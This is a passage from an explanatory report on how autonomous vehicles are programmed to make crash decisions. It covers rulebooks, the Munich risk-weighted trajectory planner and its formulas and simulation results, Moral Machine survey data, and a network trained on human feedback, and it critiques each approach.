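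The methods also deal with conflicts at different times. RSS avoids them in advance by including only compatible duties. People who write SLEEC rules have to find conflicts before release, for example by having a program check that no combination of conditions requires the robot to open and close a door at once. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this search to people's values, using simulations to find cases such as a legal overtaking manoeuvre that frightens a cyclist. A rulebook resolves conflicts while the car is driving, including ones that nobody foresaw, so it is the only one of the three methods that can choose between two unavoidable collisions.

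To make that choice, however, it needs a way to score a collision that involves several people. Suppose the car must hit either five pedestrians or one, and each person hit would absorb the same energy. Chang and colleagues' rule for pedestrians and cyclists adds up the energy over everyone involved, so hitting the five scores five times as high as hitting the one, and the car steers away from the five. The safety tier in Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner counts only the worst violation at each moment, so a second person at the same distance doesn't change the score. If a collision rule worked that way, the two trajectories would tie and a lower rule would decide. If that rule were lane keeping, the car would hit the five, so two rulebooks that both rank "do not hit people" first could make opposite choices.

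## Minimising harm with a formula

A cost function can measure everyone's danger in one unit and add it up, whereas a rulebook ranks its rules. The best-documented planner that uses such a function comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner, which combines five ethical principles. The work follows a European Commission expert group's recommendation to treat dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), added fuller results and weights from a survey.

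### Generating and sorting trajectories

The Munich planner generates many two-second trajectories around a reference path along the middle of the lane. Each trajectory is a smooth curve from the car's present position to an end state with a different combination of sideways position and speed. Five sideways positions and five speeds would give 25 trajectories. The planner repeats this every tenth of a second.

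The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest level holds those the car cannot physically drive. The second holds those that lead to a collision if everyone moves as predicted, the third holds those whose risk exceeds a set limit, and the highest holds the rest. The planner considers only the highest level that contains a trajectory, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

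If no trajectory passes every check, the Munich planner moves down a level and drops comfort and travel time from the cost function, leaving only risk. Waymo's posts do not cover this case.

### The probability of a collision

A neural network predicts where each road user will go. It uses up to two seconds of past movement and an image of the road layout to calculate the road user's most likely position at each tenth of a second, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner then adds up the probability that falls inside the area the car will occupy at that moment, and the total is the probability of a collision.

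The planner multiplies this by the harm the collision would do, and keeps each person's highest result over the two seconds. It doesn't add up the results from different moments, because a pedestrian whom the car might hit after 1.0 seconds is the same pedestrian it might hit after 1.1.

These probabilities cover only uncertainty about what other people will do, not errors in detecting people, locating the car or controlling it. The bell curve also extends over places where a vehicle could not be, such as the far side of a wall. Geisslinger acknowledges that the planner therefore underestimates the probability of a collision on the road.

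### The harm it would do

The estimate of harm begins with how much a collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

- Δv_A is the change in speed for road user A.
- m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users, and v_A and v_B are their speeds.
- α is the angle between their directions of travel.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. Her speed changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by 2.4 km/h. A second formula turns the change in speed into harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

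H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with Δv. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that H is the probability of an injury of at least grade 3 ("serious") on a standard medical scale. Pedestrians and cyclists share one set of constants, and people in vehicles have another. For vehicles, c_area depends on which side is hit.

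The scale does not distinguish a serious leg fracture from a death, since both are grade 3 or above. The researchers left this open because they did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. But German law puts human life ahead of other legal interests, including health, and a planner that uses this scale can't give life that priority.

### Five principles

Four of the five principles are terms in a weighted sum:

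J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

Here n is the number of road users, R₁ to R_n are their risks, and each w is a weight.

- **Least total risk:** J_B is the average of all the risks, (R₁ + … + R_n) / n.
- **Equal treatment:** J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** J_M is the largest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ (gamma) of 1 or more.
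- **Responsibility:** J_R is r₁R₁ + … + r_nR_n, where r is 0 for someone who bears no responsibility for the danger and always stays below 1.

The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, is the limit the planner uses to sort trajectories. It resembles the threshold T needed for Asimov's First Law, but the planner still compares the trajectories within the limit by risk.

Geisslinger shows that each principle can lead to very bad choices when used alone. A car following only equal treatment would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats them identically. A car following only priority for the worst-off would choose a certain harm of 0.7 over a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.8.

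The responsibility term multiplies a person's risk by 1 − r before the planner works out the average, so at r = 0.5 the risk is halved. To find r, the planner calculates the area each road user could reach while obeying traffic law. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. Motor vehicles also get a small r at all times because their mass endangers others. The researchers did not settle how large r should be for each violation.

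The formula printed in the 2022 paper does not divide the responsibility term by n. With four road users, the average includes a quarter of each person's risk, but an r of 0.5 subtracts half of it, so the formula would reward the car for endangering that person. Geisslinger warns of this in his dissertation and adds the division. Anyone who can read the formula can find such a mistake, which is an advantage over a trained network.

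### Weights from a survey

The 2022 paper gave all the principles equal weight as an example. For the dissertation, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which people chose between two ways of distributing risk. One question looked like this:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | Safe |
| Option B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1.0 |

Both options have an average risk of 0.24. The difference in risk between the two people is 0.48 in A and 0.08 in B, while the largest harm is 0.6 in A and 1.0 in B. Someone who chooses A therefore gives more weight to the worst-off than to equality, so w_M is greater than w_E. Nine such answers narrow down the three weights, which must add up to 1.

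After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too fast, 247 participants remained. On average, they gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to minimising total risk, 34.7 per cent to protecting the worst-off and 11.7 per cent to equality. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. But individual weights varied widely, and Geisslinger concedes that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus. Most participants were also men in their twenties.

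The weights may also have a different effect in the car. The survey question uses the largest harm as it stands, which corresponds to γ = 1. In the planner, γ shrinks the largest-harm term to bring it closer in size to the others, since real collision probabilities are tiny. A weight of 0.35 on the worst-off then has much less influence than it had in the survey.

### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

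Geisslinger gave the planner the survey weights and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. He ran all three on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and researchers had designed others to be critical. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so he left out the responsibility term.

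The table gives the total harm from all the simulated crashes. It also includes planners that used only one principle.

| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
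| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The Munich planner and the selfish planner each caused about half as much harm as the standard one, so most of the gain comes from considering risk at all. The ethical principles mainly changed who got hurt. Harm to vulnerable road users was 56 per cent lower than with the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from them to the planner's own car, but in his figures harm to people in other vehicles also rose, by 1.07, about twice the increase of 0.51 for the car itself. These totals come from a limited number of crashes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

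When the planner's only principle was to give priority to the worst-off, vulnerable people suffered more harm than they did with the selfish planner. This priority probably led the planner to avoid severe but very unlikely injuries by accepting likelier ones.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Under a stricter limit of 1 in a million, harm was higher, at 12.73. Geisslinger suggests this is because a slow or stationary car is more likely to be hit in a simulation where nobody else brakes. In another test, a limit of 1 in 10 million kept the car behind a slow scooter that it would otherwise have overtaken into heavy oncoming traffic.

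Like the threshold T, the limit does not control the risk of a whole trip if it applies to each plan separately. A car with a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in every two-second period would do so on average about once every 56 hours of driving.

Geisslinger also found that the selfish and ethical planners' trajectories were barely distinguishable in a single scenario. Outsiders can repeat the full comparison because TUMFTM's public code repository, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes the weights for all three planners. A complete run takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor.

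### A pedestrian, a cyclist and a barrier

Suppose a car with two occupants comes round a bend towards a pedestrian in its lane. It can brake and probably hit her, swerve towards an uninvolved cyclist, or steer into a crash barrier.

| | Brake | Swerve | Hit the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Risk to each occupant | 0.006 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
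| Total risk | 0.312 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Largest harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Minimising total risk means hitting the cyclist, while equal treatment and priority for the worst-off both lead to the barrier. If the pedestrian crossed against a red light and the planner sets r at 0.5, her risk counts as 0.15. Braking then has the lowest total, 0.162, so minimising total risk means hitting her instead. Setting a maximum acceptable risk does not help the planner choose, because all three options far exceed any sensible limit.

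With the survey weights and γ = 1, the combined formula gives 0.234 for braking, 0.319 for swerving and 0.111 for the barrier, so the car hits the barrier.

A small change in one estimate can also reverse the choice. If the probability of hitting the cyclist is 0.31 instead of 0.25, her risk rises to 0.248, and the barrier has the lowest total at 0.24. The prediction network might produce that difference because the cyclist wobbled, or because it had half a second less of sensor data on her.

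The result also depends on whether the planner counts people or vehicles. The Munich planner has no data on how many people are in a vehicle, and calculates risk for each road user. If its own car counts once, hitting the barrier scores 0.12 and hitting the cyclist scores 0.20, so the car hits the barrier. If the planner counted people, the car would still hit the barrier when the driver was alone, but would hit the cyclist if there was also a passenger.

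### The same options under German and EU law

Braking looks doubtful under the German and EU rule against ranking outsiders below occupants. With equal weights, the total risk is 0.24 for the barrier and 0.312 for braking. A planner that minimises weighted risk would prefer braking to the barrier only if it weighted occupants at least 1.32 times as heavily as outsiders, which the rule prohibits. A car that always brakes in its lane, as Hölzer recommends, does not use such a weight, but its manufacturer would still have to explain how choosing the option with the highest total risk of the three fits the duty to reduce harm.

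Swerving has the lowest total and passes the test of equal weights. The planner does not use the cyclist's age or any other personal characteristic, and the harm of 0.8 already reflects her vulnerability. The main objection comes from the Ethics Commission's non-binding Rule 9, which protects people who did not help create the risk. This objection applies only if a cyclist counts as one of them.

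The barrier option protects both outsiders and involves the least severe injury. Its total is 0.04 higher than that of the cyclist option, so a strict reading of the EU's instruction to minimise risk counts slightly against it. A manufacturer can remove that difficulty by weighting harm to outsiders more than 1.2 times as heavily as harm to occupants, which gives the barrier the best score. The German decree allows both equal weights and a ratio of 1.3, so one company's cars could lawfully hit the cyclist and another's the barrier. If the cyclist's probability of being hit is 0.31, the barrier scores best even with equal weights.

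Geisslinger concludes that his planner meets the legal and ethical requirements he examined, including the ban on offsetting victims against one another. He relies on the Commission's argument that a program may minimise injuries if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent. His results do not meet that condition, because harm fell by 81 per cent for vulnerable road users and by 23 per cent for the car's occupants, compared with the standard planner. Many people would still accept this as fair because all groups did better.

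### Are the weights arbitrary?

In the cyclist and barrier example, a small weight can change what the car hits. Under least total risk alone, the car hits the cyclist. If 2 per cent of the weight goes to the worst-off instead, with γ = 1, it hits the barrier. Changing γ can also change the outcome, although γ is meant to keep two terms at a similar size. With the survey weights, raising γ from 1 to 25 switches the choice from the barrier to the cyclist, because the cyclist then scores slightly lower (0.040 against 0.041).

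Geisslinger and colleagues reply that they offer a framework and that society should choose the weights, which may differ between countries. They could add that every planner makes these trade-offs, even if its developers never wrote them down. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also uses adjustable weights for the people a manoeuvre affects, and adds a term that discourages ignoring anyone.

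This is a good reason to prefer visible weights to hidden ones, but it doesn't justify any particular set. A manufacturer could at least show how sensitive its choices are to the weights by running the same scenarios with a range of plausible values and reporting every case in which the choice of victim changes. Regulators could then concentrate on those cases, since the exact weights matter little in the others.

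### Harm estimates from crash records

Crash records can reflect facts unrelated to how badly a collision hurts someone, and someone has to notice these before they can be corrected. The American data suggested that an impact on the driver's side was worse than the same impact on the passenger's side. Geisslinger traced this to the driver's seat always being occupied, while the passenger's often isn't. Without a correction, the planner would have treated passengers as safer to hit than drivers, so he made the two sides symmetrical.

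The records also give averages, and the car cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or what safety equipment it has. The fitted curve even assigns some harm to a collision with no change in speed.

Geisslinger's defence is that the underlying physics is sound, since more energy means worse injuries and an unprotected person suffers more than a protected one. That supports the order of the harm estimates, but because the formula multiplies and adds them, their sizes must also be right. If the harm from hitting the barrier is 0.16 instead of 0.20, the total risk of that option falls from 0.24 to 0.192, and the option with the least total risk changes from hitting the cyclist to hitting the barrier. The dissertation shows confidence intervals around its harm estimates, but the planner uses a single value for each collision. An auditor could ask which option the planner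 would choose at each end of the interval.

### The helmet problem

Harm estimates that take account of safety equipment create the same problem for cyclists as for Goodall's two motorcyclists. Suppose a car must steer towards one of two cyclists and has a 0.25 probability of hitting whichever one it steers towards. The harm would be 0.8 for the cyclist without a helmet and 0.6 for the one with a helmet. Multiplying probability by harm gives risks of 0.20 and 0.15, so a planner that minimises total risk steers towards the cyclist who took more care by wearing a helmet.

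One objection is that this discourages helmets. In this situation it would, since the rider's risk is 0.15 with a helmet but would be 0.10 without one, because the two riders would then tie and the car would choose between them at random. But most collisions do not involve a choice between two riders. Let q be the share that do. With a helmet, his average harm per potential collision is 0.6, because the car hits him either way. Without one, it is 0.8 in ordinary cases and 0.4 when the car chooses between two riders, which averages 0.8 − 0.4q. The helmet therefore protects him better unless q is above one half, which is very unrealistic.

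The fairness objection does not depend on q. A rider buys a helmet to protect himself, and the formula uses part of that protection to benefit someone who did not buy one. Many people would find this unfair even if it happened only once in ten years.

The Munich planner avoids the problem between cyclists because it uses the same harm curve for everyone who is unprotected. But if it chooses between the two riders at random, the average risk is 0.175 instead of 0.15. The responsibility term could also avoid the problem, since an r above 0.25 for the rider without a helmet would lead the planner to hit him instead. But the planner assigns responsibility by traffic law, so this would not work where cyclists may legally ride without helmets. It would also come close to punishing people for how they dress.

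The same problem arises when the planner compares a cyclist with a car. People in a car with good crash protection have a lower harm value, so the formula directs more collisions toward them. This result seems easier to defend, because a heavy car also endangers others more than a bicycle does. It also fits with EU law, which calls for manufacturers to consider vulnerability. A regulator therefore has to decide which kinds of protection may affect the estimate. One workable rule is to count the type of road user but ignore individual equipment. An outsider can check this by adding a helmet to a simulated cyclist and seeing whether the trajectory changes.

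### Principles that conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to the summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

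The objection about context applies particularly to priority for the worst-off. This principle comes from Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society and for people's prospects over a whole life. The planner applies it to two seconds of driving, and gives priority to the worst possible injury, however improbable, rather than to the worst-off person. In the simulations, this left vulnerable road users worse off than a selfish planner did.

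The cyclist and barrier example confirms that the principles can conflict. Geisslinger treats such conflicts as the reason for combining them, since each alone gives absurd results in some cases. He describes his planner as an engineer's first suggestion that improves on existing software, and contrasts this with the philosopher's search for a consistent theory. A weighted sum always produces a decision, but when two principles conflict, the weights determine that decision, and neither principle justifies their values. A company could not justify hitting the barrier by citing the five principles if the same principles, weighted differently, would have justified hitting the cyclist.

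Hölzer criticises Kirchmair and Paulo's 2025 book for concentrating on cases where someone will almost certainly die. He says it neglects how to assess probabilities in advance and how to weigh injuries of different severity. The Munich formula offers a method for each, though both methods are disputable.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the Munich planner assesses risk only from its own car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. Its sensors have tracked the other vehicle throughout, so the manoeuvre looks safe, but the other driver had no warning and may react badly. This criticism of how the planner handles uncertainty is sound. The researchers also say that the planner doesn't account for differences in how severely a collision would affect each side. That seems wrong, because its harm formula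 gives a pedestrian and a car very different values.

Their planner estimates how predictable the car's movements are to each person nearby. It calculates one risk from the car's point of view and another from everyone else's, then minimises the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, this reduced other road users' risk by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent, compared with a planner that used only the car's view. A planner that used only other people's view produced the highest overall risk. The researchers set the level of other people's uncertainty by hand, since models that predict how others see a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The equal split between the two views is another weight that someone has to justify.

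Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, built the Munich risk measure into a learned planner called EthicAR. During training, the network is rewarded for good driving and must keep its expected total ethical risk below a limit. If it exceeds the limit, the training program raises the penalty for risk. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, so the program replays them more often. The trained network then chooses a target speed and position, and conventional software controls the car to reach them. They report that EthicAR produced less ethical risk than comparison planners without a loss of driving performance.

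The Munich planner can store the risk figures behind each decision, as Goodall wanted. EthicAR is trained to keep the formula's average value over many situations within a limit, so meeting the limit does not guarantee an acceptable risk in any single situation.

### From simulation to the road

The prototype was too slow for a real car. On one core of a laptop processor, it needed about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, so 100 trajectories took 270 milliseconds, but the car needed a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Predicting other people's movements took another 85 milliseconds. The ethical terms accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the extra computing time, and estimating risk took nearly all the rest. Geisslinger expected faster code and parallel processing to solve this. According to Semiconductor Engineering (2026), other researchers in Munich ran a lightweight planner, which also samples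 trajectories, on automotive-grade hardware with predictable timing in January 2026.

TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) announced that the ethical software would move from simulation to EDGAR, a Volkswagen van converted into the university's research vehicle. Research software does not always make that move. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites a review of 111 publications on planning and control, which found that the work in only 44 per cent of them had reached a complete driving system. The review covered autonomous racing, where teams often have a real car to test, so the share for ordinary roads may be lower.

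EDGAR has driven in demanding traffic. TUM's *Oktoberfest* describes a test among the crowds, bicycles and rickshaws around the Munich festival, with a human ready to intervene. All About Industries (2026) reports that in June 2026 the vehicle drove through Berlin under Level 4 conditions, meaning that the system does all the driving within a defined area. Komarov (2026), in *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam*, adds that it covered the route three times while three teams from TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisations, tried out a method for assessing such cars. The Berlin drives do not establish that the five-principle formula chose EDGAR's trajectories.

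TUM has also trained a driving model on EDGAR's data. *AutoE2E* (2026) reports that the model's planned path differed from the recorded one by an average of 0.43 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.96 metres for a baseline that assumes constant velocity. This error measures how closely the model imitates recorded driving, so a car could stay within half a metre of the recorded path and still pass too close to a cyclist.

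## Learning crash decisions from human judgements

Geisslinger used a survey to set three weights in the Munich planner, but engineers wrote the formula that contains them. Developers can go further and train a model to reproduce people's judgements about crashes, so that nobody has to define harm or rank duties in advance. The car's behaviour then depends on who answered, what the researchers asked, and how the training used the answers.

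### What people approve of and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, later published in *Science* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys of American residents. For each survey, they recruited 182 to 451 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

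The participants were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each of two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to use cars that minimise casualties while they use cars that protect their own passengers.

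A government could end the dilemma by requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers when doing so would save more people. But in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. If self-driving cars prevent many ordinary crashes, a law that delays their adoption could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

The purchases were hypothetical, the participants had almost certainly never ridden in a driverless car, and the researchers warned that attitudes could change. Purchase intentions also matter less for robotaxis, whose passengers don't buy the car. Still, the car that participants preferred for themselves would protect its passengers even if that killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and the German decree and the EU regulation both forbid that.

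### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online game launched in June 2016, asked the public what a self-driving car should do in a crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each screen showed two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. In one example, a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The player clicked on the better outcome. A session had 13 such dilemmas, with one to five characters on each side. The game varied nine factors:

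- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- crossing legally or illegally
- higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. The difference for age was 0.49, which means that players choosing between a young and an old character spared the young one about 75 per cent of the time and the old one about 25 per cent. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also showed weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

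The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster covers Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern players also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

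Some of the national differences seem a poor basis for a crash-decision rule. Players in countries with greater income inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. Players in richer countries with stronger institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that trained its cars on local answers would therefore give a jaywalker less protection in a rich country than in a poor one.

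### From answers to a rule

*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a 2017 proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues to program cars from the Moral Machine's aggregated data. Lecture slides by Ravikumar outline the method. Because people disagree, a program learns several ethical cost functions from their choices, then combines them using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting.

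The data have serious gaps as a basis for learning crash decisions. Players chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues accept that the sample may not match any country's population. They describe it as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public that might adopt driverless cars early. But the cars also put other people at risk, such as elderly pedestrians who have never used the website.

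The game also left no uncertainty about what each character was or whether they would live or die. A planner has to compare, say, a 30 per cent chance of hitting an adult with a 10 per cent chance of hitting a child. No player faced that kind of choice, so the data can't be used to estimate how much extra risk to the adult people would accept. A developer could assume that people multiply probability by harm, but the resulting trade-off between risks would then come from that assumption rather than from the data.

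The law is a further obstacle. Germany and the EU ban weighting by personal characteristics in these situations, and a model trained on the raw answers would learn to favour the young. Developers could delete age from the training data, but the model might recover it from height or walking speed.

### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubt that the Moral Machine showed what people want, because its players had to choose which of two groups a car would kill. Bigman and Gray surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Among those without this option, 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men, while 97.9 per cent of those who had it chose equal treatment.

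Several of the Moral Machine's researchers replied that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. They added that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem and run a second survey, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6 per cent. But on half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

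The reply also included unpublished data from the game. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 players, the preference for the young remained strong, while the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment. The sliders started at an estimate based on each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where players left them. But the pattern was the same among those who moved them.

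Both methods therefore support ignoring gender, fitness and status, as the law requires. Their results differ on age, where about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. Because the preference about age depends so much on how the question is asked, it is a weak basis for training a car.

### Why public opinion could still matter

Awad and colleagues argue that even a rule ethicists defend well is useless if the public rejects it and refuses to use the cars. They don't claim that policymakers should adopt the majority's view. But a government that bans any preference for children should expect a backlash the first time a car spares an adult and kills a child, and should prepare its explanation in advance.

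This is a good reason to study public opinion before setting a rule, but not to train a planner on that opinion, because a regulator can learn from a survey that a rule will be unpopular and still keep it. Manufacturers also seem uninterested in the idea. An engineer interviewed by Stanford HAI calls it "deeply flawed" for a car to decide whose life is more valuable, and reports that manufacturers have generally rejected the utilitarian approach.

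### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) went from surveying people to training a network on their judgements. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to make chatbots give answers that people prefer. The network, built at Stony Brook University, is meant to take over from a car's normal software when braking can't prevent a collision.

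The network can make the car hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. It also has outputs for braking and accelerating, but the researchers disabled them. Without braking, the car loses one of its most useful options in a crash, since braking can make an impact less severe even when it can't prevent it.

Each scenario consists of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and lane position, the number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. The researchers chose numbers that CARLA, a driving simulator, could supply, but they did not drive a simulated car through the scenarios. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

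A codebook gives each scenario one correct answer under each of two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer is always to hold course, on the grounds that a car that swerves into someone uses that person as a means of saving others.

Separately, two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each action a score R that predicts the raters' choices:

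P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent. If the scores are equal, it is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The network that makes the decision then receives a combined reward:

R_total = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned

R_base covers fixed safety constraints, and R_learned is the score from the reward model. The formula has an optional term for a written ethical rule, which is off by default. Over two million practice decisions, a standard algorithm made the network more likely to choose actions with a high reward. For comparison, the researchers trained a version without human feedback, using only the reward they had written.

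### Results and what they support

The network learned the Kantian answer reliably. For the utilitarian answer, human feedback made a large difference:

| Policy | Agreement with the utilitarian answers |
|---|---|
| Always hold course | 30% |
| Always swerve left | 50% |
| Trained with human feedback | 42.5% |
| Trained without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |

The first two rows follow from the answers for all 200 scenarios. The answer was to hold course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40. The network trained with human feedback did worse than a program that always swerves left.

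Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two theories differ fundamentally in how learnable they are under human supervision. They argue that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the network learned this preference "faithfully".

The scenarios can't support a comparison between the theories, because the Kantian answer never changes and a program could ignore all 40 numbers and still get every Kantian case right. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the Kantian result as a check that the training works, which leaves only one theory under test. A fair comparison would need Kantian answers that vary. The researchers' optional Kantian term would produce some, because it penalises a swerve only if the car hits a pedestrian. Few followers of Kant would accept the codebook's rule, under which a car should hold its course and hit someone even when the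 next lane is empty.

The explanation based on the raters' values also has problems. The network trained on their feedback swerved right but never left. People who dislike redirecting harm should object to swerving in either direction, so a general reluctance to intervene doesn't explain the difference. Self-sacrifice doesn't fit well either, because the utilitarian answer counts only pedestrians, and a swerve that killed the passengers but spared every pedestrian would count as correct.

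A more ordinary explanation is that the reward model learned badly from very little data. During training, its scores levelled off while performance on the real utilitarian objective kept falling. The researchers attribute this in a caption to overfitting, meaning the model fitted random noise in the raters' choices. That contradicts their claim that the network learned the raters' preference faithfully. They could settle this by holding back some of the raters' comparisons from training and checking whether the reward model predicts them.

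The 90.3 per cent figure also needs some caution. It is the best result during training, and the researchers probably measured it differently from the 42.5 per cent, which is exactly 17 correct answers out of 40, because no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent. The gap is still large enough to show that human feedback disrupted the training.

Mbrice and colleagues limit their findings about human preferences to these two raters. But their experiment shows that developers can choose a rule, train on human feedback, and end up with a network that breaks the rule in more than half of its test cases.

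### Learned planners on the road

Companies have moved towards learned planners for ordinary driving, where they have far more data than for crashes. In older systems, engineers could trace each decision to a specific if-then rule, according to the truck developer Torc. Niendorf and Agon report in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet made a learned planner the default on its test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto. Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, whose successor, Motional, now describes a learned planner designed to imitate human driving.

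Tesla has gone furthest in learning driving decisions from human data. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes a single network that turns camera images into the car's next action. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says the company switched to this design partly because "codifying human values is really difficult". His example is a car that meets a large puddle on a two-way road. An engineer writing a cost function would have to weigh the discomfort of driving through the puddle against the risk of entering the oncoming lane. Tesla's network learns from examples when to go round. In a post quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and says that training on human data aligns robots' values with people's.

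A network trained on human judgements has no line of code that contains a crash-decision rule, but developers can still introduce one through the training data, the reward, a filter on the network's output, or a test before release. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, has published one such rule. According to *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), its software does not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one.

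### In the training data

To teach Aurora's rule by example, developers would collect recordings in which drivers brake in their lane and leave out those in which drivers swerve into someone else. The network would then probably brake in similar situations, but nothing guarantees that it would brake in a particular case or treat a new situation as similar.

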